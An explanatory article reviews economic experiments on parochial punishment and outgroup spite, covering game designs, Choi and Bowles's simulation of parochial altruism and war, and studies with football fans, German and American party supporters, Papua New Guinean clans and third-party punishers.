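# Parochial punishment and spite between groups in economic experiments

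## Groups, games and the meaning of spite

Parochial punishment is punishment whose severity depends on which group the offender or the victim belongs to. Economists and psychologists use small games played for real money to study both parochial punishment and spite between groups, in which people give up their own money so that outsiders will have less. *Parochial altruism in humans* (Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr, 2006) reports an experiment with language groups in Papua New Guinea. Observers punished an ungenerous person much more when the victim came from the observer's own group, whichever group the offender came from. Offenders expected leniency from observers in their own group, and they broke the sharing norm more often when the observer was from that group. When people enforce a rule this way, it protects insiders better than outsiders, even if both groups accept it.

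A person's ingroup is the group they belong to, and an outgroup is one they do not belong to. The group may be a nation, a political party or a few strangers whom an experimenter has given the same label. When someone pays to hurt a member of an outgroup, the reason may be spite, loyalty to a victim, fear of attack or the way the game distributes money. Much of the experimental work is designed to distinguish these reasons.

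### How an economic experiment works

Participants read the rules of a game, make choices that affect their own and other people's earnings, and usually leave with what they earned in cash. Their pay has to depend on the choices, a practice economists call induced valuation. *The Method of Experimental Economics* (Croson, 2005) contrasts it with the flat fee or course credit more common in psychology. Average earnings should roughly match what a campus job would pay for the same time. Some researchers tell participants beforehand that they will be paid for only one round, drawn at random. This saves money and keeps people from taking bigger risks as their winnings grow.

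The usual argument for using real money is that economic theory predicts what people do when they face payoffs, not what they say they would do. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021), in *Economic Games*, a guide to the method, add that people can claim to be generous on a questionnaire at no cost, whereas in a paid game anyone who wants to look kinder than they are must give up money. The same reasoning applies to hostility, since people can tick a box saying they dislike a rival group at no cost, but spending two euros to take six from a stranger leaves them poorer. Payment does not change every result, however. Croson cites a review of 74 studies in which it had a large effect on judgment and decision tasks and a smaller one on games in markets. Croson also cites a survey of 31 studies in which payment nearly always reduced the scatter of choices around the predicted outcome.

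Anonymity matters for a different reason, which is that players who knew each other's names might hold back for fear of revenge after the session, or punish to look tough. Experimenters remove most of these motives by concealing identities and letting each pair meet only once. The experimenter can often still see who chose what, and some critics have argued that participants behave well because they are being watched, so the experiments overstate how much people care about others. Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2012), in *Big experimenter is watching you! Anonymity and prosocial behavior in the laboratory*, hid the choices from the experimenter as well, in three of the most common games, and found no significant effect in any of them. This eases the concern about kindness, but it is weaker evidence about harm to outsiders, which people may be more eager to hide.

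Economists also use neutral wording. The instructions mention "deducting points" or "account A" instead of punishment or cooperation, because loaded words add noise or push everyone's choices in one direction. They almost never deceive participants, since a participant who doubts the stated payoffs is no longer playing the game that the theory describes. Experiments on groups are less neutral in one respect, because participants have to learn which group the other person belongs to. The experimenter varies that information and holds the payoffs constant.

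### The basic games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In an example from Thielmann and colleagues, each earns 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 7 and the cooperator 1. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does (7 instead of 5, or 3 instead of 1), so two players who care only about their own money will both defect and earn 3 each. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing only their own choice. Real players cooperate about 47% of the time, though the rate ranges from 5% to 97% across studies.

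The public goods game extends the same conflict to a larger group. Each member receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common account. The experimenter multiplies the total and divides it equally among all members, including those who put in nothing. Suppose four people have 20 tokens each and the experimenter doubles the account. Each token contributed then returns half a token to each of the four, so the giver loses half a token while the group as a whole gains one. If everyone gives everything, all finish with 40, but each would do better still by keeping their own 20 while the others gave. On average, people contribute around 40% of what they have. Bartoš and Levely (2023), in *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies*, describe how contributions start high and fall over repeated rounds, because many people are willing to give only if others do and aim slightly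 below the group average. Cooperation can last if members are allowed to pay to punish one another.

The dictator game is simpler. One player, the dictator, receives a sum and decides how much to give to a recipient, who has no say. Dictators gain nothing by giving, yet they give away about 30% on average. Roughly a third keep everything, and another third give half or more.

The third-party punishment game adds an observer who neither gains nor loses from the dictator's choice. The observer can spend points to reduce what the dictator keeps, and each point spent typically removes three. Suppose the dictator starts with 100 points, the recipient with none and the observer with 50, and the dictator gives nothing. If the observer spends 10 points, the dictator drops to 70 and the observer to 40, while the recipient still has nothing. The three players together have lost 40 points, and an observer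 who cared only about money would never have punished. Researchers often use the strategy method, in which observers state in advance what they would deduct for each possible transfer. This yields data even on transfers that dictators rarely make.

This game suits the study of parochial punishment because the experimenter can assign the offender and the victim separately to the observer's ingroup or to an outgroup. This gives four combinations with the same offence and payoffs. Some observers no doubt punish because they resent a dictator having twice as much as they do, but that gap is the same in all four combinations, so it cannot explain differences in punishment between them.

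### What counts as spite

Spite means paying to lower someone else's payoff with no material gain to oneself or one's group. Outgroup spite is spite aimed at people because they belong to the outgroup. The cleanest measure is the money-burning game, also known as the joy-of-destruction game, in which two players start with equal sums and each may pay to destroy part of the other's. Burning the other player's money does not protect one's own. Neither player has done anything wrong or is richer than the other, so there is no obvious reason to burn money out of punishment or envy. Some people still do, and Bartoš and Levely report that they can become more willing to destroy when the starting sums are unequal.

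Punishing an offence, like spite, costs the punisher money and lowers the target's payoff, so the two can look the same in the accounts. An observer who deducts points only from stingy dictators is responding to what they did, but no offence explains deductions from outsiders who split the money evenly. It is harder to classify an observer who punishes only stingy dictators but takes more from outsiders than from insiders. The extra deduction might be hostility toward the outsiders or indulgence toward the insiders, and the two amounts alone do not show which. People also do not always punish to defend a norm. In public goods games, some players pay to punish the members who contributed most, presumably in revenge for earlier punishment, and this is more common where the rule of law is weaker.

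Harm done for gain is easier to recognise in principle. When a player defects against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperator loses 4 points but the defector gains 2, and that gain may be the whole motive. Thielmann and colleagues distinguish greed, the wish to have as much as possible, from competitiveness, the wish to be ahead, and from spite, the wish that the other should have as little as possible. All three lead to defection. To separate them, researchers change the game so that selfish behaviour no longer increases the player's earnings. In one variant of the dictator game, the dictator's earnings are fixed and the dictator decides only how much the recipient gets, so greed cannot explain leaving the recipient with little. Competitiveness is harder to rule out, because anyone who spends one point to destroy three of another player's points gains two points relative to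 the victim. Under the material definition such harm still counts as spite, since being further ahead of a stranger brings in no money. Separating spite from the pursuit of gain is also a problem on a larger scale, in contests between groups, where spending above the equilibrium level may reflect hostility or only a strong wish to win.

People may also harm an outgroup out of fear that its members will harm them, and this pre-emptive harm looks like an unprovoked attack. *Parochial reciprocity* (Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues, 2023) separated pre-emptive from unprovoked harm in an online experiment with 973 American supporters of the Democratic Party, who faced Republicans as the outgroup. The Republicans' choices could reduce the Democrats' earnings in one condition but not in the other. Fear would not easily explain harm done in the second condition.

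### The parochial altruism hypothesis

Parochial altruism is the hypothesis that willingness to sacrifice for the ingroup and willingness to harm outgroups are linked. Its best-known evolutionary version comes from Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*. They started from the puzzle that natural selection within a group should remove both traits. People who sacrifice for their group have less to live on than members who don't, and people who are hostile to strangers miss out on trade and on help in bad years.

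Their model is a computer simulation of 20 groups of foragers, each with 26 members per generation. Every individual is either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant, which gives four types. Altruists give up *c* to contribute to a public good worth *b*, which the whole group shares. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains *g* from every tolerant person in the other group. The payoffs in peace are as follows, where *A* is the share of altruists in one's own group, *T* is the share of tolerant people in the other group and *n* is group size.

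| Type | Payoff in peace |
|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | *bA* − *c* |
| Tolerant altruist | *bA* − *c* + *gnT* |
| Parochial nonaltruist | *bA* |
| Tolerant nonaltruist | *bA* + *gnT* |

The parochial altruist does worst and the tolerant nonaltruist does best, but war can reverse this. The more parochials two groups contain, the more likely a meeting between them is to turn hostile. The probability that a hostile meeting becomes a war equals the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists, because evenly matched groups avoid damaging fights. Only parochial altruists fight, since nonaltruists will not risk death for other members of their group. In the main simulations, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger side wins, the losing group suffers further deaths in proportion to the imbalance, and the winners' children take the empty places.

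Neither trait can spread without the other, because tolerant altruists lose out by helping others and conquer nobody, while parochial nonaltruists give up the benefits of peace but do not fight. A group with many people who have both traits can overrun its neighbours, even though each of its fighters would leave more offspring by being tolerant or selfish. The simulated population spent most of its time near one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% were altruists, about 15% were parochial, and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, both shares were around 85%, three-quarters of meetings were hostile, and war killed 3.6% of the population per generation. That death rate is less than a third of the one Choi and Bowles take from ethnographic and archaeological evidence. The population could pass from the peaceful state to the warlike one in under 200 generations,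 or about 5,000 years. Larger groups and more migration between them made parochial altruists rarer, because both reduce the differences between groups that the process depends on.

Choi and Bowles apply the model to the experiment in Papua New Guinea. They reason that tolerant altruists would punish offenders from any group, whereas parochial altruists would punish more severely when the victim was an insider. They also note that, with a punishment ratio of three to one, punishing an outsider leaves the punisher's group better off relative to the other group. On this account, behaviour that counts as spite in the laboratory, where it earns nothing, could have helped groups survive. They state explicitly that they have shown only how a warlike genetic predisposition could have evolved together with altruism, not that one exists.

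Choi and Bowles's hypothesis is about origins, so experiments on living people can support or undermine it but not settle it. Evidence that people harm outsiders unprovoked, at a cost to themselves and with no personal reward, would count in its favour, but Columbus and colleagues judge such evidence to be scant. Another common test asks whether the people who give most to their own group are also the most hostile to others. That test bears more on the idea that a single disposition underlies both behaviours than on the simulation, in which children inherit the two traits independently. In the simulation's warlike state, about two-thirds of the population have both traits, no more than would be expected if traits with a frequency of 85% each combined at random. Choi and Bowles also acknowledge that teaching and other social experience can redirect or override parochialism. Peaceful behaviour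 in a modern laboratory would therefore not by itself refute a violent prehistory, and hostile behaviour there could have been learned.

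## Helping one's own group versus harming the other

In most games about conflict between groups, a single act helps insiders and hurts outsiders, so a player's choice does not show whether the motive was loyalty or spite. The standard example is the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, in which two groups of three face each other. In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) gave each player €40 to keep or contribute. A contribution paid €20 to each of the three insiders, including the contributor, and took €20 from each of the three outsiders, so the contributor lost €20 overall. Keeping the money was also ambiguous, because the player may have been selfish or unwilling to hurt anyone.

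A simple formula shows why the game cannot separate these motives. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, write a person's satisfaction with an outcome as

*u* = *x* + *αx*ᵢ + *γx*ₒ

where *x* is the person's own payoff, *x*ᵢ the payoff of a typical insider and *x*ₒ that of a typical outsider. The weight *α* is positive for people who care about insiders, and *γ* is negative for people who want outsiders to have less. Contributing in the game above changes *u* by −20 + 20*α* − 20*γ*, which is positive whenever *α* − *γ* is greater than 1. A person who cares a great deal about insiders and nothing about outsiders (*α* = 1.2, *γ* = 0) will contribute. So will a person who cares nothing about insiders but dislikes outsiders (*α* = 0, *γ* = −1.2).

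### The maximising-difference game

Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation*, separated helping one's own group from harming the other by adding a second pool. In their intergroup prisoner's dilemma–maximising difference game, players can keep their money, put it in an ingroup pool that benefits insiders without affecting outsiders, or put it in a harm pool that benefits insiders equally but also hurts outsiders.

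Columbus and colleagues used a version with two groups of three players, each with 100 units. Each unit in the ingroup pool pays 0.5 to every member of the contributor's group, including the contributor. A unit in the harm pool pays the same and also takes 0.5 from every member of the other group. The table shows what happens when one player puts all 100 units in one place.

| Where the 100 units go | The player | Each other insider | Each outsider | All six players together |
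|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private account | +100 | 0 | 0 | +100 |
| Ingroup pool | +50 | +50 | 0 | +150 |
| Harm pool | +50 | +50 | −50 | 0 |

Both pools cost the player 50 units compared with keeping the money, and both earn the three insiders 150 units in total. If all six players use the ingroup pool, each earns 150. If all six use the harm pool, the gains and losses cancel and each earns nothing from the game. (Columbus and colleagues added a fixed 100 units per player so that nobody could finish below zero.)

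Under the formula, the harm pool is better than the ingroup pool only for a person whose *γ* is negative. Because the extra harm is free, however, even a faint dislike of outsiders is enough to make a player choose the harm pool, and a player who is indifferent to them might pick either pool at random. The harm pool therefore probably attracts some people who would never pay to hurt anyone.

According to Weisel and Böhm, players in the ordinary game put about 30% of their money into the only pool available, which helped their own group and hurt the other. When Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv added a pool that helped the ingroup without hurting outsiders, the share going to the harmful pool fell to about 6%, and total contributions rose. Most of what looked like aggression in the ordinary game was a wish to help insiders, and some of the people who had kept their money were presumably avoiding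 harm to the other group.

Players also mostly avoided harming the other group when the same groups met repeatedly. In one experiment, some groups first played several rounds in which they could help insiders only by hurting outsiders. Even after this history of conflict, they mostly stopped doing harm once the ingroup pool became available. Across the single and repeated versions, players put 4 to 6% of their money in the harm pool and 35 to 55% in the two pools together, so roughly 30 to 50% went to the ingroup pool.

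### Football fans and party supporters

Groups formed in a laboratory have no old grudges, so the low figures might not carry over to real enemies. Weisel and Böhm therefore recruited 395 fans of four German football clubs, mostly through fan forums and supporters' clubs. Each fan joined two other supporters of the same club. Their opponents supported the same club, a club with no special rivalry with theirs, or their club's local rival, such as Schalke for fans of Borussia Dortmund. Only six of the participants would be paid what they had earned.

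In the maximising-difference game, 56% of the fans chose the ingroup pool and 23% chose the harm pool, about four times the rate of harm in the laboratory groups. Hatred of the rival club does not seem to be the main cause, because fans who contributed were as likely to choose harm against other fans of their own club as against their derby rivals. This comparison is imprecise, since Weisel and Böhm spread the 395 fans over nine conditions, but a competitive streak, or the habit of wanting one's side to win, would fit the results better.

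Rivalry did matter when fans could refuse to help. In a second version of the game, the alternative to the ingroup pool was a shared pool that paid €20 to every insider and outsider. The two pools again cost the same, so a fan could include the outsiders for free. Overall, 35% of fans left them out, compared with 60% of those who faced their derby rivals. Leaving outsiders out takes nothing from them, so it falls short of spite, although each outsider gets €20 less than they could have.

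Weisel and Böhm also found, among 1,550 students who supported one of Germany's four mainstream parties, that strong political rivalry made students less willing to help the other group but did not significantly increase active harm. The exception was the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party that supporters of all four mainstream parties regarded as morally opposed to them. When matched against NPD supporters, about half of the students who contributed chose the pool that harmed the other group. When students could have helped NPD supporters at no extra cost, 85% of those who contributed declined. The students may have seen the harm as a penalty for supporting the NPD, which would make it closer to punishment than to spite, but the game does not distinguish between the two.

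### Parochial reciprocity

Columbus and colleagues propose a different explanation of harm to outsiders, parochial reciprocity, in which people attack outgroups that have harmed their own group or that they expect to harm it, and leave peaceful outgroups alone. A group that retaliates gains a reputation for toughness, which deters attackers, so its members have reason to reward those who fight. Attacks on peaceful neighbours, by contrast, invite revenge on the whole group. Among the Waorani of Ecuador, for example, people were reluctant to live with the fiercest raiders because of the danger of return raids. Experiments on pre-emptive strikes also suggest that people attack mainly when the other side could attack them.

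The experiment with 973 Democrats tested this account against parochial altruism. On the first day, participants made choices that traded their own earnings against those of another Democrat or a Republican, which measured how much they valued each group's welfare. On the second day, they predicted how Democrats and Republicans would divide their 100 units, earning more for accurate predictions. Then they played the maximising-difference game. The Republicans knew that any harm they chose would take effect only half the time. Each Democrat made one decision for when the harm would take effect (the threat condition) and another for when it would not (the no-threat condition).

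On average, the Democrats kept 44% of their units, put 36% in the ingroup pool and used 19% for harm. They put 22.5 units in the harm pool under threat and 16.6 without it. The total they gave to the two pools hardly changed, so the threat led them to shift units from the ingroup pool to the harm pool. The next table shows how many units the statistical model predicts for people one standard deviation below or above the average on each measure, holding the other measures constant.

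| Measure | Harm by people who scored low | Harm by people who scored high |
|---|---|---|
| Expects Republicans to do harm (threat) | 19.9 | 25.0 |
| Expects Republicans to do harm (no threat) | 15.7 | 17.5 |
| Expects fellow Democrats to do harm | 12.5 | 26.6 |
| Values Democrats' welfare | 18.9 | 20.2 |
| Values Republicans' welfare | 22.3 | 16.7 |

Democrats who expected an attack did more harm than those who did not, but the difference was small and not statistically significant when the attack could not hurt them. This supports parochial reciprocity. Participants who valued fellow Democrats more were not significantly more harmful, which counts against the idea that devotion to one's own group breeds hostility to others, but those who disliked Republicans more did more harm. Beliefs about what others would do together explained 19% of the variation in harm, while the two measures of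 preference explained only 5%.

Removing the threat reduced harm by about a quarter, so self-defence cannot account for the other three-quarters. Columbus and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment eliminated harm almost entirely by giving the outgroup no decision to make, whereas Republicans in their own experiment could still show ill will even when it had no effect. Resentment of that ill will might explain some of the remaining harm, but Democrats who expected more ill will did not do significantly more harm in the no-threat condition.

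What people expected of fellow Democrats was the best predictor, but it is also the hardest to interpret. People may conform to what their group does, or expect its approval for joining in. Columbus and colleagues measured these beliefs but did not vary them, so they cannot rule out that people who already intended to do harm assumed others felt the same way. The groups also met only once, so nobody could gain the reputation for toughness on which the theory relies.

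### Strong aggression

Cacault, Goette and colleagues (2015) question whether people rarely harm outsiders without provocation. In *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*, they argue that the maximising-difference game makes people look more peaceful than they are, because both groups can do harm and players may hold back for fear of retaliation. They therefore designed a game in which the victims could not respond, and looked for what they call strong aggression, meaning harm that has no strategic purpose and brings the aggressors' group nothing it could not have had peacefully.

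They recruited 144 students in Lausanne and divided them into groups of three, with shirts whose colour depended on their role in the experiment. Each student received 30 units in each of six rounds. One third of the students played an ordinary public goods game, and another third played the same game while a group of aggressors could reduce their earnings. The aggressors could keep their units or invest them in three projects:

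- **Project A** doubled each unit and divided the result among the three insiders, with the extra unit coming from the experimenter.
- **Project B** paid insiders exactly the same, but the extra unit came from the victims.
- **Project C** destroyed the unit and took one unit from the victims, so everyone involved was worse off or no better off.

The aggressors invested about 9 of their 30 units in Project A, 5 in Project B and 1 in Project C. They therefore spent about a fifth of their money on the harmful projects, close to the 17% that Democrats spent on harm when Republicans posed no threat. When the students later explained their choices in their own words, 17 of the 33 who had used Project B said they wanted to harm the other group, and 12 of those 17 said they also wanted to benefit their own. Only 18 of the 48 students used Project C, and 12 of them said they did so to harm the other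 group. Confusion is unlikely to be the main explanation, since most of the 18 used it at least twice.

These results show that some people will hurt harmless strangers and admit to it, but the reason is less clear. Project B is a cheap way to do harm, because the investor gets back two-thirds of each unit and so pays a third of a unit to take a whole one from the victims. The students also had no way to harm members of their own group or people who belonged to neither, so the experiment cannot show that they harmed the victims *because* they were outsiders. Some might have destroyed anyone's money. Cacault and colleagues do rule out a wish to reduce inequality, which is a common motive for destroying money. Destroying money made earnings less equal in their experiment, whereas it made them more equal in an earlier experiment by Zizzo.

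Later results do not fit well with the claim that fear of retaliation keeps people peaceful in the symmetric game. When Columbus and colleagues removed the Republicans' ability to do damage, the Democrats did less harm. However, the players never met again, and fear of retaliation could well have more effect in a game with several rounds.

Cacault and colleagues also found some support for a link between aggression and cooperation. Aggressors gave about 21% more of their money to their three projects combined than students in the ordinary public goods game gave to their one project. The gap appeared mainly in the last three rounds, when contributions in the ordinary game were collapsing. The difference over all six rounds was only marginally significant, and much of the money went into harming the other group, so the result is weak evidence that having someone to attack makes people more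 generous to insiders.

### Whether generous people are more hostile to outsiders

In *Prosociality in the economic Dictator Game is associated with less parochialism*, Mosleh, Stewart and colleagues (2020) tested whether generous people are more parochial. They randomly assigned 4,846 online workers to a yellow or a purple team. The workers reported how close they felt to each team, took part in a team vote and then decided how much of 40 cents to share with a stranger who had not been in the game. More generous workers felt closer to both teams, but generosity was more strongly associated with closeness to the opposing team. In the vote, nobody earned anything unless a large majority chose the same colour, and generous workers were slightly more willing to switch to the other team's colour when it was ahead. The associations were weak, with standardised coefficients between 0.05 and 0.14,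 but all were in the direction of less parochialism.

Earlier studies variously found that generosity and parochialism were positively related, negatively related or unrelated. Columbus and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between the value people put on Democrats' welfare and the value they put on Republicans' welfare. This correlation is partly an artefact of how researchers usually measure such preferences. Completely selfish people give nothing to insiders or outsiders, whatever they think of the other group, so they make the two kinds of generosity look connected.

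Böhm and colleagues measured altruism and parochialism separately. For altruism, participants divided money between themselves and another person. For parochialism, they divided money between an insider and an outsider while their own pay stayed fixed, so selfishness could not affect their choice. More altruistic participants tended to treat insiders and outsiders more equally, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.62 among German students, German football fans and two samples of Americans. The correlation was absent among 111 Nyangatom men in Ethiopia, whose people regularly fight deadly conflicts with neighbouring groups.

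If a single disposition made people both kind to insiders and cruel to outsiders, the correlation would run in the opposite direction. The new measures give some support to Choi and Bowles's model, which treats altruism and parochialism as separate traits. Among 193 Dortmund and Schalke fans playing an ordinary intergroup prisoner's dilemma, those who were both altruistic and parochial contributed most to the conflict. The same combination predicted use of the harm pool among 425 American Democrats and Republicans in the maximising-difference game. Columbus and colleagues found otherwise, perhaps because measuring parochialism separately makes a small effect of altruism easier to detect. However, the statistical model explained only 4% of the variation in harm, compared with 21% of the variation in peaceful contributions to the ingroup.

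One result conflicts with the model, in which agents are parochial toward either every other group or none. Böhm and colleagues asked 236 Americans about pairs of groups, such as Christians and Muslims or meat-eaters and non-meat-eaters. Each person then divided money between members of the pair they saw as most in conflict, and between members of the pair they saw as least in conflict. People favoured insiders slightly more when they saw more conflict, while their general altruism stayed the same. Parochialism therefore seems to depend partly on who the outsiders are.

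### How common pure outgroup spite is

Harm counts as pure outgroup spite only if the person pays something for it beyond the cost of helping insiders, and insiders gain nothing from it. The victims must have done no harm and be unable to do any. The person must also treat outsiders worse than people in neither group, since otherwise the motive might be a general pleasure in destruction. Choosing the harm pool does not qualify, because the harm is free and the contribution still benefits insiders. Project C comes closest, though it lacks the comparison with people in neither group. Aggressors put about 3% of their money into it, and a quarter of them said they had used it to harm the other group.

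Böhm and colleagues call people weakly parochial if they give an insider as much as possible, and strongly parochial if they would let the insider earn less to make an outsider even poorer. In the second case, the insider bears the loss, not the person choosing. Of 2,156 observations across the five studies, 94% fell into four types that combine selfishness or altruism with either weak parochialism or equal treatment of the two groups. Strong parochialism can therefore account for no more than 6%. Even among the Nyangatom, for whom the outsider belonged to a hostile neighbouring group, 100 of the 111 men were weakly parochial.

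## How third parties punish when the offender or the victim is one of their own

People seldom pay to hurt an outsider who has done nothing wrong, but they may punish a guilty outsider harder than a guilty insider. Several theories explain why observers who have lost nothing would pay to punish, but they differ on which of the four combinations of offender and victim (each an insider or an outsider) should provoke the most punishment.

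One theory holds that punishment exists to keep a group's own members cooperating. Observers should then be harshest when one insider cheats another, and should care little about what outsiders do among themselves. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Group membership and adolescents' third-party punishment*, call this the norms-focused hypothesis and contrast it with the mere preferences hypothesis, that people forgive insiders more easily because they like them better. If so, the offender's group should affect punishment whoever the victim is. If observers instead act out of loyalty to victims, they should punish anyone who cheats an insider. The deterrence account is that observers punish people who seem likely to mistreat them next, and someone who cheats an insider gives them reason to worry.

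| Offender | Victim | Keeping insiders cooperative | Preference for insiders | Loyalty to victims | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Insider | Harshest | Mild | Harsh | Harsh |
| Outsider | Insider | Milder | Harsh | Harsh | Harshest |
| Insider | Outsider | Milder | Mild | Mild | Mild |
| Outsider | Outsider | Little or none | Harsh | Mild | Unclear |

The deterrence account makes no clear prediction about offences among outsiders. An outsider who cheats their own people might treat the observer even worse, or the offence might have no bearing on anyone else.

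### Two clans in Papua New Guinea

Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr tested all four combinations with two clans, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika. The dictator received 10 kina, the national currency, and could give any whole number of them to a recipient who had nothing. The observer had 5 kina and could spend none, one or two to punish the dictator. Each kina the observer spent took three from the dictator. Under the strategy method, observers chose how much to spend for each of the 11 possible transfers.

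Many participants had little or no schooling, so Bernhard explained the game to each of them in Pidgin, using coins and cups. Anyone who could not answer the test questions left with the attendance fee of 3 kina. Those who stayed learned which clans the two other players came from, but not who they were. Contrary to the usual practice in economics, the instructions used the word "punish". This may have raised the overall level of punishment, but it cannot explain differences between the combinations, because everyone heard the same word. The limit of 2 kina is a bigger problem, because observers who wanted to spend more could not, so the experiment may understate how much the victim's clan mattered.

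Even so, the victim's clan affected punishment more than the offender's did. This pattern fits loyalty to victims and, at least for offences against insiders, deterrence. It fits less well with a simple preference for insiders, which would have made the offender's clan decisive.

Right after the decisions, Bernhard and colleagues asked dictators and observers how much they thought most observers would pay to punish transfers of 0, 5 and 10 kina. Dictators who expected leniency when they broke the sharing norm in front of their own clan were at best partly right, since an insider who cheated another insider could still expect punishment. Bernhard and colleagues found their results puzzling for theories in which punishment evolved because groups with cooperative members outlasted other groups. Those theories concern behaviour within a group, but these observers also paid to punish in disputes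 between members of different groups.

Observers can also side with a victim without punishing anyone. *Intergroup bias influences third-party punishment and compensation* describes a game in which 163 observers could either punish the dictator or compensate the recipient. They often spared dictators from their own group and compensated the victims instead, including victims from the outgroup. When an outsider treated an insider unfairly, they punished as often as they compensated. Observers therefore seem to be loyal to victims but somewhat reluctant to hurt insiders, and a game that offers only punishment partly hides this. In *Third-party fairness maintenance in five types of group relationships*, observers could also do nothing, and they tended to stay out of unfairness among outsiders, especially when the dictator and the recipient came from the same outgroup.

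### Favouring insiders or discriminating against outsiders

Researchers need offenders who belong to neither group to distinguish harshness toward outsiders (outgroup discrimination) from leniency toward insiders (ingroup favouritism). *Intergroup bias in third-party punishment stems from both ingroup favoritism and outgroup discrimination* (Schiller, Baumgartner and Knoch, 2014) included such offenders. Its 89 participants in Switzerland were interested in football or politics, and the outgroup was a rival club or party.

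The offence took place in a prisoner's dilemma. Two players had 20 points each and chose whether to keep them or pass them to the other player, which doubled them. If one kept the points and the other passed them, the first ended with 60 and the second with nothing. The participants saw 15 such pairs of decisions and received 10 points each time, which they could keep or use to punish one of the players at the usual rate of one to three. Ten points were worth one Swiss franc, or about a dollar. The other player was always an insider, because earlier experiments had shown that observers react most strongly when the victim is one of their own. The table shows the average number of points participants spent on punishment.

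| What the player did to an insider | Player from the outgroup | Unaffiliated player | Player from the ingroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defected | 3.85 | 2.61 | 1.99 |
| Cooperated | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

Participants spent 1.86 points more on punishing outsiders who defected than on punishing insiders who did. Extra harshness toward outsiders (outgroup discrimination) accounts for about two-thirds of this gap (3.85 − 2.61 = 1.24 points), and ingroup favouritism accounts for the rest (2.61 − 1.99 = 0.62 points). Both were statistically significant, although the evidence for favouritism was weaker (p = .033).

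The second row helps to show how much of the discrimination depended on an offence. Participants spent 0.74 points more on punishing cooperative outsiders than on punishing cooperative unaffiliated players. If the same hostility added the same amount when outsiders defected, about 60% of the discrimination did not depend on an offence, and the remaining 0.50 points was a response to the defection. That 0.50 just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = .052), and its margin of error is about half a point in either direction. The data are therefore compatible with the offence accounting for none of the discrimination or for most of it.

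The 0.74 points come close to pure outgroup spite. The outsiders had cooperated with an insider, the participants gained nothing by hurting them, and they hardly punished unaffiliated players who had behaved in the same way. Punishing was also cheap, at about nine cents for 0.93 points. The amounts varied so much between people that a minority probably did most of the punishing. Participants could punish but not reward, so some may have punished because they thought the researchers expected it. That would explain why they singled out the outsiders only if they had also guessed that the experiment was about group bias.

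After the game, participants rated how far three motives had influenced their decisions. Those who discriminated most against outsiders reported a stronger wish for retribution against them than against unaffiliated offenders, and expected more satisfaction from punishing them. They did not report a stronger wish to improve the outsiders' future behaviour. Those who were more lenient toward insiders reported weaker wishes both for retribution and to reform them. These motives explained only 15% of the variation in discrimination and 19% in favouritism, and participants may have come up with reasons for their choices afterwards.

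The game probably encouraged leniency toward insiders because both players moved at the same time, so a player who defected might have been greedy or merely afraid of being cheated. Schiller and colleagues suggest that observers gave insiders the benefit of the doubt, and they note that the bias can reverse when guilt is certain. Discrimination may also have been stronger because the groups were rivals.

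A general dislike of outsiders does not seem to explain why they are punished more. *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection* reports two studies in which people who had received an unequal outcome were more likely to punish outsiders than insiders, but no more likely to reject them as partners. If they had just disliked outsiders, they should have avoided them too. However, these people were victims, and third-party observers may have different motives.

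The bias against outside offenders appears at all ages, according to the reviews and meta-analyses that Zhang and colleagues cite. Their own survey gave 306 Chinese pupils aged 12 to 15 a scenario in which a student shared a prize of 100 yuan with a singing partner and kept 80. Pupils chose a harsher punishment when the student was from another class than when he was a classmate (r = 0.38). Boys also found the split less unfair and felt less angry when a classmate had made it. Because this was a questionnaire, punishing cost the pupils nothing and hurt nobody.

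People also commonly favour insiders when they can help others. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014), a meta-analysis of cooperation experiments, found a small to medium effect in favour of insiders. In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, the odds of a generous choice were 4.6 times as high when the other person was an insider, and the preference appeared in every country. Neither result shows how much of the bias in punishment comes from hostility.

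### Whether the offender seems dangerous

According to the deterrence account, humans evolved in small communities where someone who cheated a neighbour might well cheat the onlookers next. Onlookers who punished early could protect themselves and their families. People may have inherited the anger that prompted such punishment and still feel it in a laboratory, where they will never meet the offender again.

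In *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016) tested this without using groups. The dictator divided $10, and the observer could spend up to $5, with each dollar removing a fifth of what the dictator had kept. To measure how much they valued the recipient and the observer, the dictators also made a series of choices about each of them, such as whether to keep $10 or give the other person $20. For each possible division of the $10, the observers guessed these choices and earned 25 cents per correct guess.

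Observers inferred that a dictator who was mean to the recipient would also value the observers themselves less, and these inferences predicted how much they punished. In a second study, some observers also learned how the dictator had treated them personally, and that treatment then drove their punishment. This result doesn't fit the idea that people punish to uphold a norm, because an offence against a stranger should then count as much as an offence against themselves.

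Delton and Krasnow (2017), in *The psychology of deterrence explains why group membership matters for third-party punishment*, then varied the groups of all three players. Observers gave the harshest punishment to outsiders who treated the recipient badly. This counts against the idea that punishment mainly keeps insiders cooperative, because observers would then punish cheating insiders most. Observers also did not punish outsiders in general, as a norm of hostility to the outgroup would predict. They punished most when they expected the dictator to treat them worst, especially when the mix of groups gave them reason to expect better.

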